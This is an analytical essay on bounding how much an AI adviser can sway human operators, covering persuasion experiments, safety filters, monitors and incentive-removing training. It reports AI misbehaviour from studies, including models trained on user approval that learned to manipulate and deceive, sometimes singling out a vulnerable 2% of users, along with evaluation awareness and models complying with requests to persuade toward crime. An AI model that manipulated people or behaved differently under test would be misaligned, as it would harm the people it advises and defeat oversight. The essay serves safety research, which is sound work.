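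Among participants who first opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for different groups of human persuaders. Overall, the AI's share was 16.5 percentage points higher. So at least 16.5% of opponents would have switched for the AI but not for a human persuader. The true share could be as high as 48%, because some people might have switched only for a human. No experiment can narrow this range just by comparing groups, because nobody can have the same first conversation with both an AI and a human.

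The AI's lead was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined, and in those 45 it ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points. The narrow range is reassuring evidence that the lead does not depend heavily on age, politics or the other traits they recorded. It is weak evidence against the existence of a small minority of very susceptible people, who could be spread evenly across all 49 subgroups.

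Differences between AI systems are also hard to rule out. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), five models tried to persuade people while hiding that they were doing so. Their success rates ranged from 28.7% to 50.6%, compared with 20% expected by chance. No difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, which is good reason to believe that the overall effect does not come from a single model. But a test with few participants can miss a large difference, so a proof about the most persuasive of the five cannot use their average. In another part of the experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 had a success rate of 37.5% with 80 people, and an envelope would need to use the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, which ran from 26.8% to 48.2%.

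### From opinions to actions

The claim about the relay concerns an action, and a change of opinion may not lead to one. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured effects on both attitudes and behaviour, with 14,779 people. AI conversations raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but the study found no evidence that the effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated. So a questionnaire about how much operators trust the relay could not replace a count of overrides.

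The fourth experiment in the contest with human experts also measured an action. Eighteen canvassers, from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, competed against Claude Opus 4.6 to get people to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, both relative to an unrelated chat.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review backed by many governments, lists an experiment that is closer to the control room example. Its 108 participants had a $30 financial incentive and 30 minutes for a realistic task with 40,000 words of documents. An AI system that tried to make them fail raised their error rate by 40 percentage points. A 40-point rise in overrides would be 4,000 times the limit in the control room, but errors in a long and confusing task are much easier to cause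 than an override by a trained operator.

None of these experiments could have measured an action as rare as the override. If 1 in 10,000 people does something after a conversation, an experiment with 1,000 people in each condition will probably not record a single case. The experiments show which kinds of output have large effects, but a developer has to count the rare events separately.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI systems in experiments are often at least as effective as non-experts at changing people's views, and that evidence from real-world use remains limited. The report appeared in February 2026, before Hackenburg and colleagues published their results against debaters and canvassers, so its comparison with non-experts is now too cautious for written conversations. Evidence from real-world use is still limited. The report suggests that influence may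 be weaker outside the laboratory because reaching people costs money, they lose more by being wrong, and they hear competing views.

Some of these reasons apply to the control room more than others. The adviser reaches the operator on every shift at no extra cost. But the operator may lose their job for wrongly overriding a relay, and can check the adviser's claims against the relay's own display. Experience with AI would not necessarily protect the operator. The report cites evidence that people who know a lot about AI or use it often are just as likely to be deceived, and that labelling text as AI-generated has not proved effective against manipulation.

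### How long the effect lasts

In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in the contest with human experts, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered about their political attitudes, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. People who had been asked to donate made a new decision about four and a half months later, and by then neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

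One conversation therefore seems to have a small lasting influence. An adviser talks to the same people every day, though, and nobody knows whether the effects of many conversations add up. Suppose they did, with one conversation a month that moves people by 12.9 points, and a share r of any remaining effect surviving each month. The total would approach

12.9/(1 − r).

If r is 0.4, as the one-month follow-up suggests, the total is about 22 points. If the effect fades to 14% after ten months, as the AI's did, r is about 0.82 and the total is about 72 points. The second figure is implausible for most people on a 100-point scale, and both ignore that people may grow tired of an argument. But they show that an author cannot use the effect of one conversation as the limit for a year of conversations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also mentions research suggesting that AI content tends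 to persuade people more when their use of the system is long and personal.

### Systems that search for weak points

Most persuasion experiments test strategies that researchers thought of, but a safety proof also has to cover strategies that only a search would find. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) gave an early demonstration of such a search in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They fitted neural networks to people's choices in simple laboratory tasks, trained an adversary against these networks, and then tested it on real participants. The adversary steered the participants' choices towards the ones it had been trained to produce.

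The search used a model of people instead of the people themselves. An adviser with a good model of its operators could likewise test thousands of messages without sending any, so no failed attempts would appear in the logs. Work on vision also found that weaknesses can carry over from models to people. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that small image changes designed to mislead a neural network also affect how people classify the image, though far less than they affect machines.

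A search can also happen during ordinary training. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained language models to earn approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

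That result is a serious problem for anyone who tests an adviser on a small group. A trial with 20 randomly chosen operators has a two in three chance of including nobody from a vulnerable 2% minority. A trial needs 149 operators to have a 95% chance of including at least one. If the adviser could make each vulnerable operator override on every shift, the overall rate would be 2%, or 200 times the limit, even though the other 98% of operators would see nothing wrong with the adviser.

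Williams and Carroll simulated their users, and real people may be harder to predict. The 2025 experiments provide some evidence from real conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations with participants to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, a language model wrote 12 or 20 possible replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This increased the persuasive effect of open-source models by 2.3 points, and of commercial models by only 0.6 points.

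For comparison, an adviser that sends the best of 12 drafts can make a harmful message up to 12 times as likely at each turn. The measured gain was much smaller. One small model, for example, went from about 6 to about 9 points. That does not make the factor of 12 too cautious, because average opinion shifts through many ordinary replies, whereas an override might come from one unusual reply that the reward model happens to score highly.

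### Performative power

Hardt and colleagues defined a measure of how far a company can steer its users in *Performative Power* (2022). Let U be the set of users, z(u) the data on user u as things are, and z_f(u) the data if the company took some action f from a set F. The performative power is

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) · Σ over u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where "sup" means the least upper limit, E the expected value, and "dist" a chosen measure of distance. P is therefore the average change in users under the action that changes them most. If F includes personalised actions, each user can get a different treatment.

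The definition fits a safety claim well. In the control room, let the action be any policy of the adviser, and let the distance be 1 if the operator overrides the relay in only one of the two cases, with and without the adviser, and 0 otherwise. Then

rate with the adviser ≤ 1/100,000 + P,

and the claim holds if P is at most 9 in 100,000. It does not matter whether the adviser informs, persuades or manipulates, because P counts every change in the outcome.

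*Performative Power* estimates the measure for search advertising, using data from Narayanan and Kalyanam (2015). Showing an advertisement in the first position instead of the second produced 480 more clicks per 100,000 appearances, an increase equal to 21% of the average click rate in the second position. Since the search company can change the order, P is at least 0.0048.

People click on advertisements far more readily than they override relays, so the figure does not carry over, but the form of the result does. P is the largest effect over all possible actions, so measuring one action can only show that P is at least as large as that action's effect. Similarly, the persuasion experiments show that an AI system can move people by 13 points, but someone may find a method that moves them by 30. A lower bound is what a regulator needs to show that a company has too much power, but a safety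 proof needs an upper bound. Experiments can provide one only if F is a short list of actions and the developer tests them all, or if the developer measures one fixed policy and never lets the system depart from it.

### What developers test before release

Some AI developers now test their models for manipulation. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks and weapons among the misuse capabilities that the company tracks. Google DeepMind (2026) calls the capability level for manipulation exploratory.

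*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) explains the method behind the company's tests of Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers recruited 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India to make decisions about public policy, investments or health. Some participants read cards that favoured one option, and others talked to a model with a hidden goal of promoting it. In one version, the researchers also instructed the model to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. In the other, they instructed it not to deceive the participant.

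In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained such a technique when the model had instructions to use them, and 8.8% when it did not. Both versions changed people's views on policy more than the cards did, but their effects did not differ significantly. A filter that removed every appeal to guilt might therefore leave most of the influence in place, so counting manipulative phrases cannot replace measuring what people do.

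The results also varied by subject and country. In health, the model without manipulative instructions was less effective than the cards at strengthening the views people already had. Twenty-two of the 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US showed a significant difference. A developer who measured an envelope in British control rooms would therefore need new evidence before using it in Indian ones.

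Anthropic's documents from 2026 cover other parts of the problem. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, 2026) includes tests of honesty, user wellbeing and evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to notice that it is being tested. Evaluation awareness matters for measuring influence because an adviser that recognises a test could behave better there than in use. In the *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic, 2026), the tests under the company's scaling policy concern chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and severe misalignment. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* describes Anthropic's test of whether Claude Mythos Preview could run an influence campaign by itself on simulated social media, with moderation and opponents to overcome.

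Independent researchers have also tested what models will attempt. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that many leading models readily complied when asked to persuade other people to commit a crime. These tests and simulated campaigns can alert a developer to a dangerous model, but they involve no human audience, so they can't measure how often operators override a relay. Google DeepMind's experiments involve people, but they compare the odds of fairly common decisions between groups, which is again an average effect.

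### Thirty thousand clean shifts

A developer who wants an upper limit on a rare event can simply count. Suppose the probability of an override is p on every shift, independently of the others. The probability of seeing none in n shifts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The earlier figures of 30,000 clean shifts for a limit of 1 in 10,000 and 300,000 for 1 in 100,000 come from it. A single override makes the test much longer:

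| Overrides seen | Upper limit | Shifts for 1 in 10,000 | Shifts for 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 | 470,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 | 630,000 |

The developer has to fix n in advance. If they planned 30,000 shifts, saw an override and then extended the test to 47,000, the adviser would have two chances to pass, so the confidence would be below 95%.

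A good adviser can fail this test by bad luck. If overrides stay at the old rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance of 30,000 shifts without an override is 74%, so about one harmless adviser in four fails. Good advisers are more likely to fail the stricter test, which requires 300,000 shifts without an override. An adviser with half the permitted rate, 1 in 200,000, has only a 22% chance of passing. To pass nine times out of ten, an adviser would need a true rate of about 1 in 2.8 million.

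Bad advisers can also pass by luck, especially if many are tested. Suppose a developer tests ten versions, and each leads to overrides in 1 of 10,000 shifts or slightly more. Each has a nearly 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. If the developer releases that version and reports only its clean record, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. To keep the chance that any of the ten passes at 5%, the developer would have to require about 53,000 clean shifts from each version.

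### Who and what the sample covers

The rule of three assumes that shifts are independent, but 30,000 shifts can come from very few people. Suppose 100 operators work 300 shifts each, and none ever overrides the relay. If susceptibility is a lasting trait, the developer has only 100 independent observations, and the 95% upper limit on the share of susceptible operators is 3/100, or 3%. If those operators override on every shift, the override rate in other control rooms could be 300 times the limit of 1 in 10,000. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 operators are susceptible, the developer would need to observe 30,000 different operators, far more than any one grid company employs.

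A developer can avoid this extrapolation by releasing the adviser only to the operators who took part in the test. The clean record then covers the people who use the adviser, as long as they don't change. New staff would need a trial period with an interlock before they worked without one. A group of 149 operators would probably include someone from a 2% minority, but a clean result from that group can't rule out smaller minorities.

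The sample also covers only the messages the adviser sent, in the proportions it sent them. Suppose one message makes every operator override, but the adviser sends it in only 1 of 100,000 shifts. The test will probably miss this message, but the measured limit is still correct because such a rare message adds little to the overall rate. The limit fails if the message becomes more common, which could happen if a storm damages many relays or if further training rewards the adviser for quick decisions.

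Some of the evidence has to come from simulators, where a dangerous message can do no damage, but operators may behave differently there than on a real shift. They may override more readily because they know that nobody will lose power, which would make the estimate cautious. They might also be more careful, since they know that someone is watching.

### When a new model replaces the tested one

A more capable model may send messages that the tested one never sent, so the old result no longer covers it. In the 2025 experiments, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved people by 8.6 points on average and the March 2025 version by 11.8, an increase of more than a third. The two versions had about the same estimated scale but different training after the initial phase. Both were called GPT-4o, so the name would not have alerted an operator to the change.

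A developer can't work out from a model's size how wide a margin its successor will need, so it has to test again. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effect grew by 1.8 points with every tenfold increase in computing power among models they had trained for conversation in the same way, but they found no reliable relationship with scale among models that had their developers' own training.

The old evidence carries over in one case, when the new model makes no message more than κ times as likely as the tested model did in the same situation, and operators respond to each message as before. The rate of overrides then grows by at most a factor of κ, as with a quantilizer. If there were no overrides in n shifts with the tested model, the upper limit on the new model's rate is 3κ/n. With a κ of 10, showing that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 takes 300,000 shifts without an override instead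 of 30,000. But the limit on likelihood has to hold for every message the new model might send, and comparing the two models on a sample of messages can't establish that. A model that explains faults its predecessor could not explain will certainly break this limit, since the predecessor had almost no chance of producing some of those explanations.

Without such a limit, the count restarts at zero with each new model, as it does when people have to be measured again after a release. A test of 30,000 shifts takes 100 days at 100 desks. The two versions of GPT-4o came out less than eight months apart, so this test would have taken up more than two fifths of the time between them. A test of 300,000 shifts takes 1,000 days. If it had started the day the first version came out, it would have finished more than two years after the second was released.

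## Guarding against a bound that turns out to be wrong

A clean test record does not guarantee that an envelope is correct, and the people tested may change afterwards. An author should therefore expect the operator to fall outside the envelope on some shifts, and work out the consequences.

### What an error rate per step is worth

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula by which a proved property holds over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε limits the chance per step that the world model is wrong. If each step is one shift and ε is 1 in 100,000, this minimum probability is only about 90% over 10,000 shifts. A company with 100 control rooms and three shifts a day works that many shifts in 33 days, so it would have to accept up to a 10% chance each month that the model is wrong during at least one shift.

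The formula comes from multiplying conditional probabilities:

P(no error in n shifts) = P(none in shift 1) × P(none in shift 2, given none before) × …

Each factor is at least 1 − ε if the chance of an error is at most ε after every error-free history that can occur. The shifts need not be independent. But the history includes the adviser's messages, so ε has to hold for the messages the adviser actually chooses. An average error rate over messages that colleagues once wrote, or over drafts the adviser did not send, does not establish this bound.

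The model's error rate across all drafts can be far lower than its error rate on the messages the adviser sends. Suppose the adviser writes 1,000 drafts, of which 100 would lead to an override. The world model identifies 99 of those 100, and the verifier rejects them, so the model is wrong about only 1 draft in 1,000. The adviser sends whichever of the remaining 901 has the highest score. If the score favours persuasive messages and the missed draft is the most persuasive, the adviser sends that draft every time, and the model is wrong about every message the operator reads.

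Limiting the selection limits the damage, as it did for the quantilizer. Sending the best of k drafts multiplies the risk by at most k, here starting from an error probability of 1 in 100,000:

| Drafts per shift | Error per shift, at most | Chance of 10,000 shifts without an error, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 90% |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 37% |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% |

Model errors also count towards the limit on overrides. If the proof shows a rate of at most r while the operator stays within the envelope, the real rate is at most r + ε. With an ε of 1 in 100,000, the proof has to show a rate of at most 9 in 100,000 to support a claim of 10 in 100,000. With ten drafts per shift, ε alone could add up to the whole limit.

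Another way to deal with selection is to prove a bound that holds whatever the system chooses. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) does this for AI agents that operate software tools. A filter decides which actions the agent may take, and the bound on irreversible harm holds, with a chosen level of confidence, for every agent behind that filter. The paper builds a filter from the logs of a scripted agent and tests it on that agent and three language models. Using one agent's logs for other agents is reasonable when the environment is software, which usually responds to a command the same way whoever sends it. Logs of a scripted adviser would show only how operators respond to its script, not to a language model that can write anything.

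### Beliefs as part of the state

A car accelerating towards stopped traffic may soon be unable to avoid a crash, even though it has not hit anything yet. Control engineers handle such cases with a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces it if it might leave no safe way to continue. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) extends this idea to conversations. In the paper's example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot recommends a bowl without saying which kind, the child may later put a metal one in the microwave. A safety filter should replace that initial advice with a recommendation to use a microwave-safe bowl.

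The model has three parts that change over time: the state of the world, the person's internal state (beliefs and intentions), and the AI's internal state. The AI cannot observe the person's beliefs, so its internal state represents the set of beliefs and world states that are possible given what it knows. A function of this state returns the set of actions the person might take next. This is an output-dependent envelope, and the designer chooses its width. It can include every action or exclude some, such as a harmful act by someone who understands the consequences.

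Let z be the AI's internal state and ℓ(z) the distance to the nearest failure, which is negative once a failure has occurred. Leaving out random observations, the value of a starting state z₀ is

V(z₀) = max over AI policies of min over human policies of min over t of ℓ(zₜ).

If V(z₀) is at least zero, the AI has a policy that prevents failure for every allowed human behaviour. The filter lets a proposed output through if this fallback policy would still succeed afterwards, and replaces the output if not.

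Suppose a control-room operator's suspicion of the relay has four levels, from 0 to 3, and the chance of an override exceeds 1 in 100,000 only at level 3. Suppose also that experiments have shown that a warning raises suspicion by at most one level and that a plain table of readings never raises it. The filter cannot measure the operator's level, so it tracks the highest one possible. If the operator starts at 0, the highest possible level is 1 after the first warning and 2 after the second. A third warning could bring the operator to level 3, so the filter sends the table instead, even though the earlier warnings may have had no effect. If there is evidence that operators return to level 0 after finding the relay sound on its own display, the filter can start again from 0 after each such check.

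A rule that judged each message separately would have to allow every warning or none, because the same warning is safe at level 0 and dangerous at level 2. Tracking the level avoids this, and it also reduces the billion possible histories of a month to a single number.

However, the method depends on an effective fallback. If the table could also raise suspicion by one level, perhaps because a sudden lack of comment looks ominous, the operator might reach level 3 whatever the filter did, and no starting level would be safe. The filter also relies on the assumption that one warning never raises suspicion by more than one level. Modelling beliefs makes such an assumption more useful, but the assumption itself has to come from experiments.

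Bajcsy and Fisac prove that a system that starts in a safe state stays safe behind such a filter, whatever its ordinary policy is, as long as people act within the allowed set. "Safe" here means that the AI's internal state never indicates a failure. They acknowledge that an AI may not notice some harms, such as the effect of an insulting remark on its reader. An operator who has stopped thinking critically about the relay would be another example. They also expect developers to have only statistical assurances, not hard guarantees, for the foreseeable future, because these systems learn their components from data.

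Researchers have started to verify learned filters of this kind for robots. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) concentrates verification on regions where the robot is likely to infer the other party's intentions correctly, which makes the filter substantially more permissive than one verified without regard to how reliable the inference is. This makes sense on a road, but a persuasive adviser might change operators in ways that don't show in their behaviour until the night of the override, and the inference would then fail when the proof most depends on it.

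### The people inside existing filters

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) tests a safety filter for language models. The filter is a small language model called ReGuard, trained to predict whether an output would lead to failure several steps later and, if so, to replace it. In one simulation, ReGuard advised a driver who had to steer around obstacles.

The driver was another language model, a fixed version of Llama 3.1. It played either a driver without special instructions or one who followed advice only when convinced that it was particularly urgent. With ReGuard, the first driver's failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4%, and the second's from 67.8% to 57.1%. ReGuard intervened in 62% of the time steps with the first driver and 72% with the second. The experimenters had included the right manoeuvre in the prompt, so ReGuard did not have to work it out.

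ReGuard learned to persuade the reluctant driver by stressing the danger and putting its recommendation in capital letters. The persuasion served a good end in this case, but a filter that replaces one message with another still influences people, so the envelope must include their responses to the replacements. The method also no longer covers the worst case over human behaviours, since ReGuard advised one fixed model of a driver in only two roles.

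ReGuard overestimated its fallback's ability to recover even when it steered a simulated car directly, with no person in the loop. It identified only 56% of the actions from which the fallback then failed to recover. It still reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 39.5% for the best of the general-purpose models that Pandya and colleagues prompted to do the same task.

*Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (Picano and Niyato, 2026) models a user's relationship with a chatbot in five stages, from using it as a tool to letting it replace human relationships. The last stage counts as harm. Before each reply, the system chooses among five strategies, from encouraging companionship to redirecting the user to other people. It may choose a strategy only if some continuation keeps the estimated probability of harm over the next eight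 turns within a set tolerance. This must hold under each of three models of the user.

They simulated 600 conversations of 30 turns for each method. With a tolerance of 5%, the results were:

| Method | Conversations that reached harm | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most helpful reply | 99.8% | 1.00 |
| Imitation of typical chatbots | 67.7% | 0.76 |
| Filter that considers only the latest message | 2.7% | 0.67 |
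| Planning two turns ahead | 2.7% | 0.67 |
| Planning seven turns ahead | 0.2% | 0.62 |

The planner that looked two turns ahead did no better than the much simpler filter. Picano and Niyato found that tracking the relationship over time matters more when protective replies have only a weak effect, because the system cannot wait until the user is close to harm before using them. The strength of these fallback replies is therefore one of the first things for a developer to measure.

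The planner's most probable estimate of the user's stage was wrong on 44% of turns when it planned two turns ahead. The low rate of harm therefore did not depend on estimating the stage accurately, but it did depend on the user models being roughly right. All three models lie within 25% of a nominal user, so the bound does not apply to somebody twice as susceptible. Picano and Niyato took some of the nominal values from studies of real conversations, but they found no published figure for the chance that a relationship escalates after a neutral reply and set it at 6%.

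They also assume that the same strategy is the most protective for every user at every stage. That is false if redirecting a lonely user to other people sometimes feels like rejection and deepens the dependence, and a simulation that builds in the assumption cannot reveal the error.

### Monitors and fallback controllers

A safety filter acts on the world model's predictions, so a developer has to compare those predictions with what people actually do to find out whether the model is wrong. Ammann recommends a runtime monitor that tracks the system in use and switches it to a more cautious policy when observations depart from the predictions.

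Her example is a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot that learned to play in a simulation. The engineers approximated the contact between the paddle's soft rubber and the ball with three extra springs. Nobody has certified how inaccurate this approximation may be, but a monitor could detect when real shots differ from its predictions and switch to a backup controller.

Ammann also describes the black-box simplex architecture, which reduces the amount to prove by pairing an advanced controller with a simple, cautious one. The verifier only has to show, over at least two steps, that the system stays where the cautious controller could still bring it back to safety, rather than show that the advanced controller is safe forever. If the next steps might leave that region, the cautious controller takes over. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a related measure, approving the AI for a limited period,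 after which operations stop or switch to a safe mode unless the verifier has approved it again. They point out that stopping is not always safe, as with the controller of a moving car, so the backup has to suit the task.

In the control room, the cautious controller could be ordinary software that displays the readings without comment. Returning a person to safety is harder than returning a robot arm to its resting position, because the operator still believes the adviser's old messages after it is switched off. In the contest between AI and human persuaders, most of the effect of one conversation had faded five to ten months later. If beliefs about the relay fade at a similar pace, recovery takes months, but the simplex design relies on recovery beginning with the next step.

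Checks over short horizons also miss slow changes. Suppose that growing trust in the adviser raises the override rate by 2% of its current value each week, starting from 1 in 100,000. A weekly check finds almost no change, but the rate passes 1 in 10,000 after 117 weeks. If each check assumes a new operator, the adviser passes every time. The check can work only if the starting state includes the operator's current trust, which somebody then has to measure.

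*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) includes this kind of memory in a driving simulation. The road resets after each of 20 encounters with a robot car, but the simulated driver's beliefs carry over. The driver is cautious while unsure what the robot will do, but abruptly becomes aggressive after finding it predictable for six time steps in a row. If operators changed similarly, a monitor that extrapolated from a gradual trend would miss the sudden change.

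Suppose next that a new release immediately raises the override rate to 1 in 1,000. With 100 desks, the first override comes after about three days on average. At the old rate, the same desks would see one about every eleven months, so the developer can withdraw the adviser after a single override without causing frequent false alarms. This rule adds a new limit to the proof. Each release causes about one override before the fallback takes over, however wrong the envelope is.

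This limit on the number of overrides holds only if overrides happen one at a time, the system reacts immediately, and operators behave as before once the adviser is gone. The first condition may fail if all 100 rooms receive the same message in the same shift. Even when the limit holds, it does not help if a single override can black out a city.

The developer might look for earlier signs, such as how often operators open the override panel. Such a sign is useful only if there is evidence that it comes before real overrides. The petition experiment found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour, which is a reason not to assume this.

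Human observers are a weaker safeguard than they appear because they may read the same messages as the people they observe. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant components each fail with probability at most 1/n, and they fail independently, both fail with probability at most 1/n². Suppose the adviser misleads the operator on 1 shift in 1,000, and the supervisor who reviews the shift is also misled 1 time in 1,000. Both people are wrong once in a million shifts if their errors are independent, but once in 1,000 if the same convincing report misleads both, in which case the supervisor adds no protection. The monitor should therefore count overrides from the relay's electronic log, without asking anyone whether they seemed justified.

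Monitoring is useful even with a safety proof, because the proof shows that the system is safe if people stay within the envelope, and a monitor provides evidence on whether they do. Hatfield-Dodds thought monitoring was an excellent idea, but said it would be "entirely pointless" for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. That would be true of an unconditional guarantee, but this one depends on how people behave.

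However, his remark is a fair criticism of the name "guaranteed safe". A researcher who works on the approach made a similar point in the same discussion. He compared its guarantees to layers of Swiss cheese, each with holes that other layers should cover, and said that "guaranteed" is then a misnomer. Such layering is less reassuring when a system can influence people, because a single message can get through every layer that relies on human judgement.

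### Training that does not reward influence

A monitor reacts only after people have changed, so a developer can also try to remove the system's incentive to change them. That incentive can be strong, as in the experiments where models trained for user approval learned to target the few susceptible users.

Besides the oracle with a short list of answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a counterfactual oracle. In a small, random share of cases, software hides the oracle's answer before anyone can read it. The developer waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for its accuracy. In all other cases people read the answer, and the oracle's reward is a fixed amount that does not depend on the outcome. In symbols, with the fixed amount set to zero,

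reward = E × accuracy(answer, outcome),

where E is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise.

The oracle's answer affects its reward only when nobody has read it, so the oracle gains nothing from a self-fulfilling forecast. Its best answer is what would happen if nobody read it. This works for a question such as tonight's peak load, which can be measured later, but not for an explanation of a strange fault, which no later measurement can score. As with the short list, each reward must depend on one answer alone. Otherwise, the oracle could use the answers people do read to make their behaviour more predictable on shifts when its answer stays hidden.

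The hidden answers also give the developer a random sample of shifts without a message, which is the comparison needed to measure the messages' effect on the other shifts.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a more general method. The designer labels some parts of the state as delicate, such as a person's beliefs. Training then counts only those effects of an action on the reward that do not pass through the delicate parts.

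Suppose a plan saves £5,000 if the operator approves it. The operator approves 60% of the time if the message is plain and 90% of the time if it is flattering. Ordinary training values the plain message at £3,000 and the flattering one at £4,500, so it teaches the adviser to flatter. A path-specific objective calculates both values with the operator's attitude fixed at what it would be after a plain message, so both messages are worth £3,000. A plan that saves £7,000 is worth £4,200, so the adviser still has a reason to improve its plans.

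The objective does not penalise flattery, though. The flattering message and the plain one score the same, so other features of the training may determine which one the adviser sends. The designer also has to know how the operator would have responded to the plain message, which again requires evidence about people. An explanation is useful only because it changes what the operator believes, so if the designer labels all the operator's beliefs as delicate, the adviser has no reason to explain anything well.

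*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that can change the preferences by which people judge them. Most training methods assume that preferences stay the same. If they do not, these methods may reward a system for changing them, even in ways people would not want.

Suppose operators rate each shift's advice from 0 to 10. They give explained plans a 6 and bare orders a 3, but after ten shifts they get used to bare orders and give them a 9. Over ten shifts, explained plans earn 60 points and bare orders 30. Over 30 shifts, explained plans earn 180 and bare orders 210. Bare orders come out ahead only after 20 shifts, so an adviser trained on a shorter period earns no extra points by changing the operators' taste. Carroll and colleagues also find that the period over which a system optimises matters, and that adjusting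 it may partly reduce unwanted influence.

Judging the whole month by the operators' original taste instead would give the bare orders 90 points, but people's original preferences are not always better. A new operator who finds the relay's display tedious may come to value it, and an adviser that had to respect the original taste could not teach the operator to do so. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what the system should aim for when preferences change. They found that each either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious, and concluded that there may be no straightforward solution.

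All these methods help the proof by reducing the selection problem behind ε, because an adviser with no reason to influence people is less likely to search for messages about which the world model is wrong. But something with no goals can still change what people do, as heavy rain changes how they drive, so removing the adviser's incentive to influence people does not limit how much it influences them.

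Suppose a perfect counterfactual oracle forecasts each night's peak load. After a forecast above 90% of the limit, operators override the relay on 1 shift in 1,000, and after any other forecast on 1 in 100,000. In a cold winter, the high forecast is correct on 20% of shifts. The override rate is then

0.2 × 1/1,000 + 0.8 × 1/100,000 ≈ 2.1 in 10,000,

about twice what the claim allows. Every forecast was accurate, and the oracle had nothing to gain from any of the overrides.
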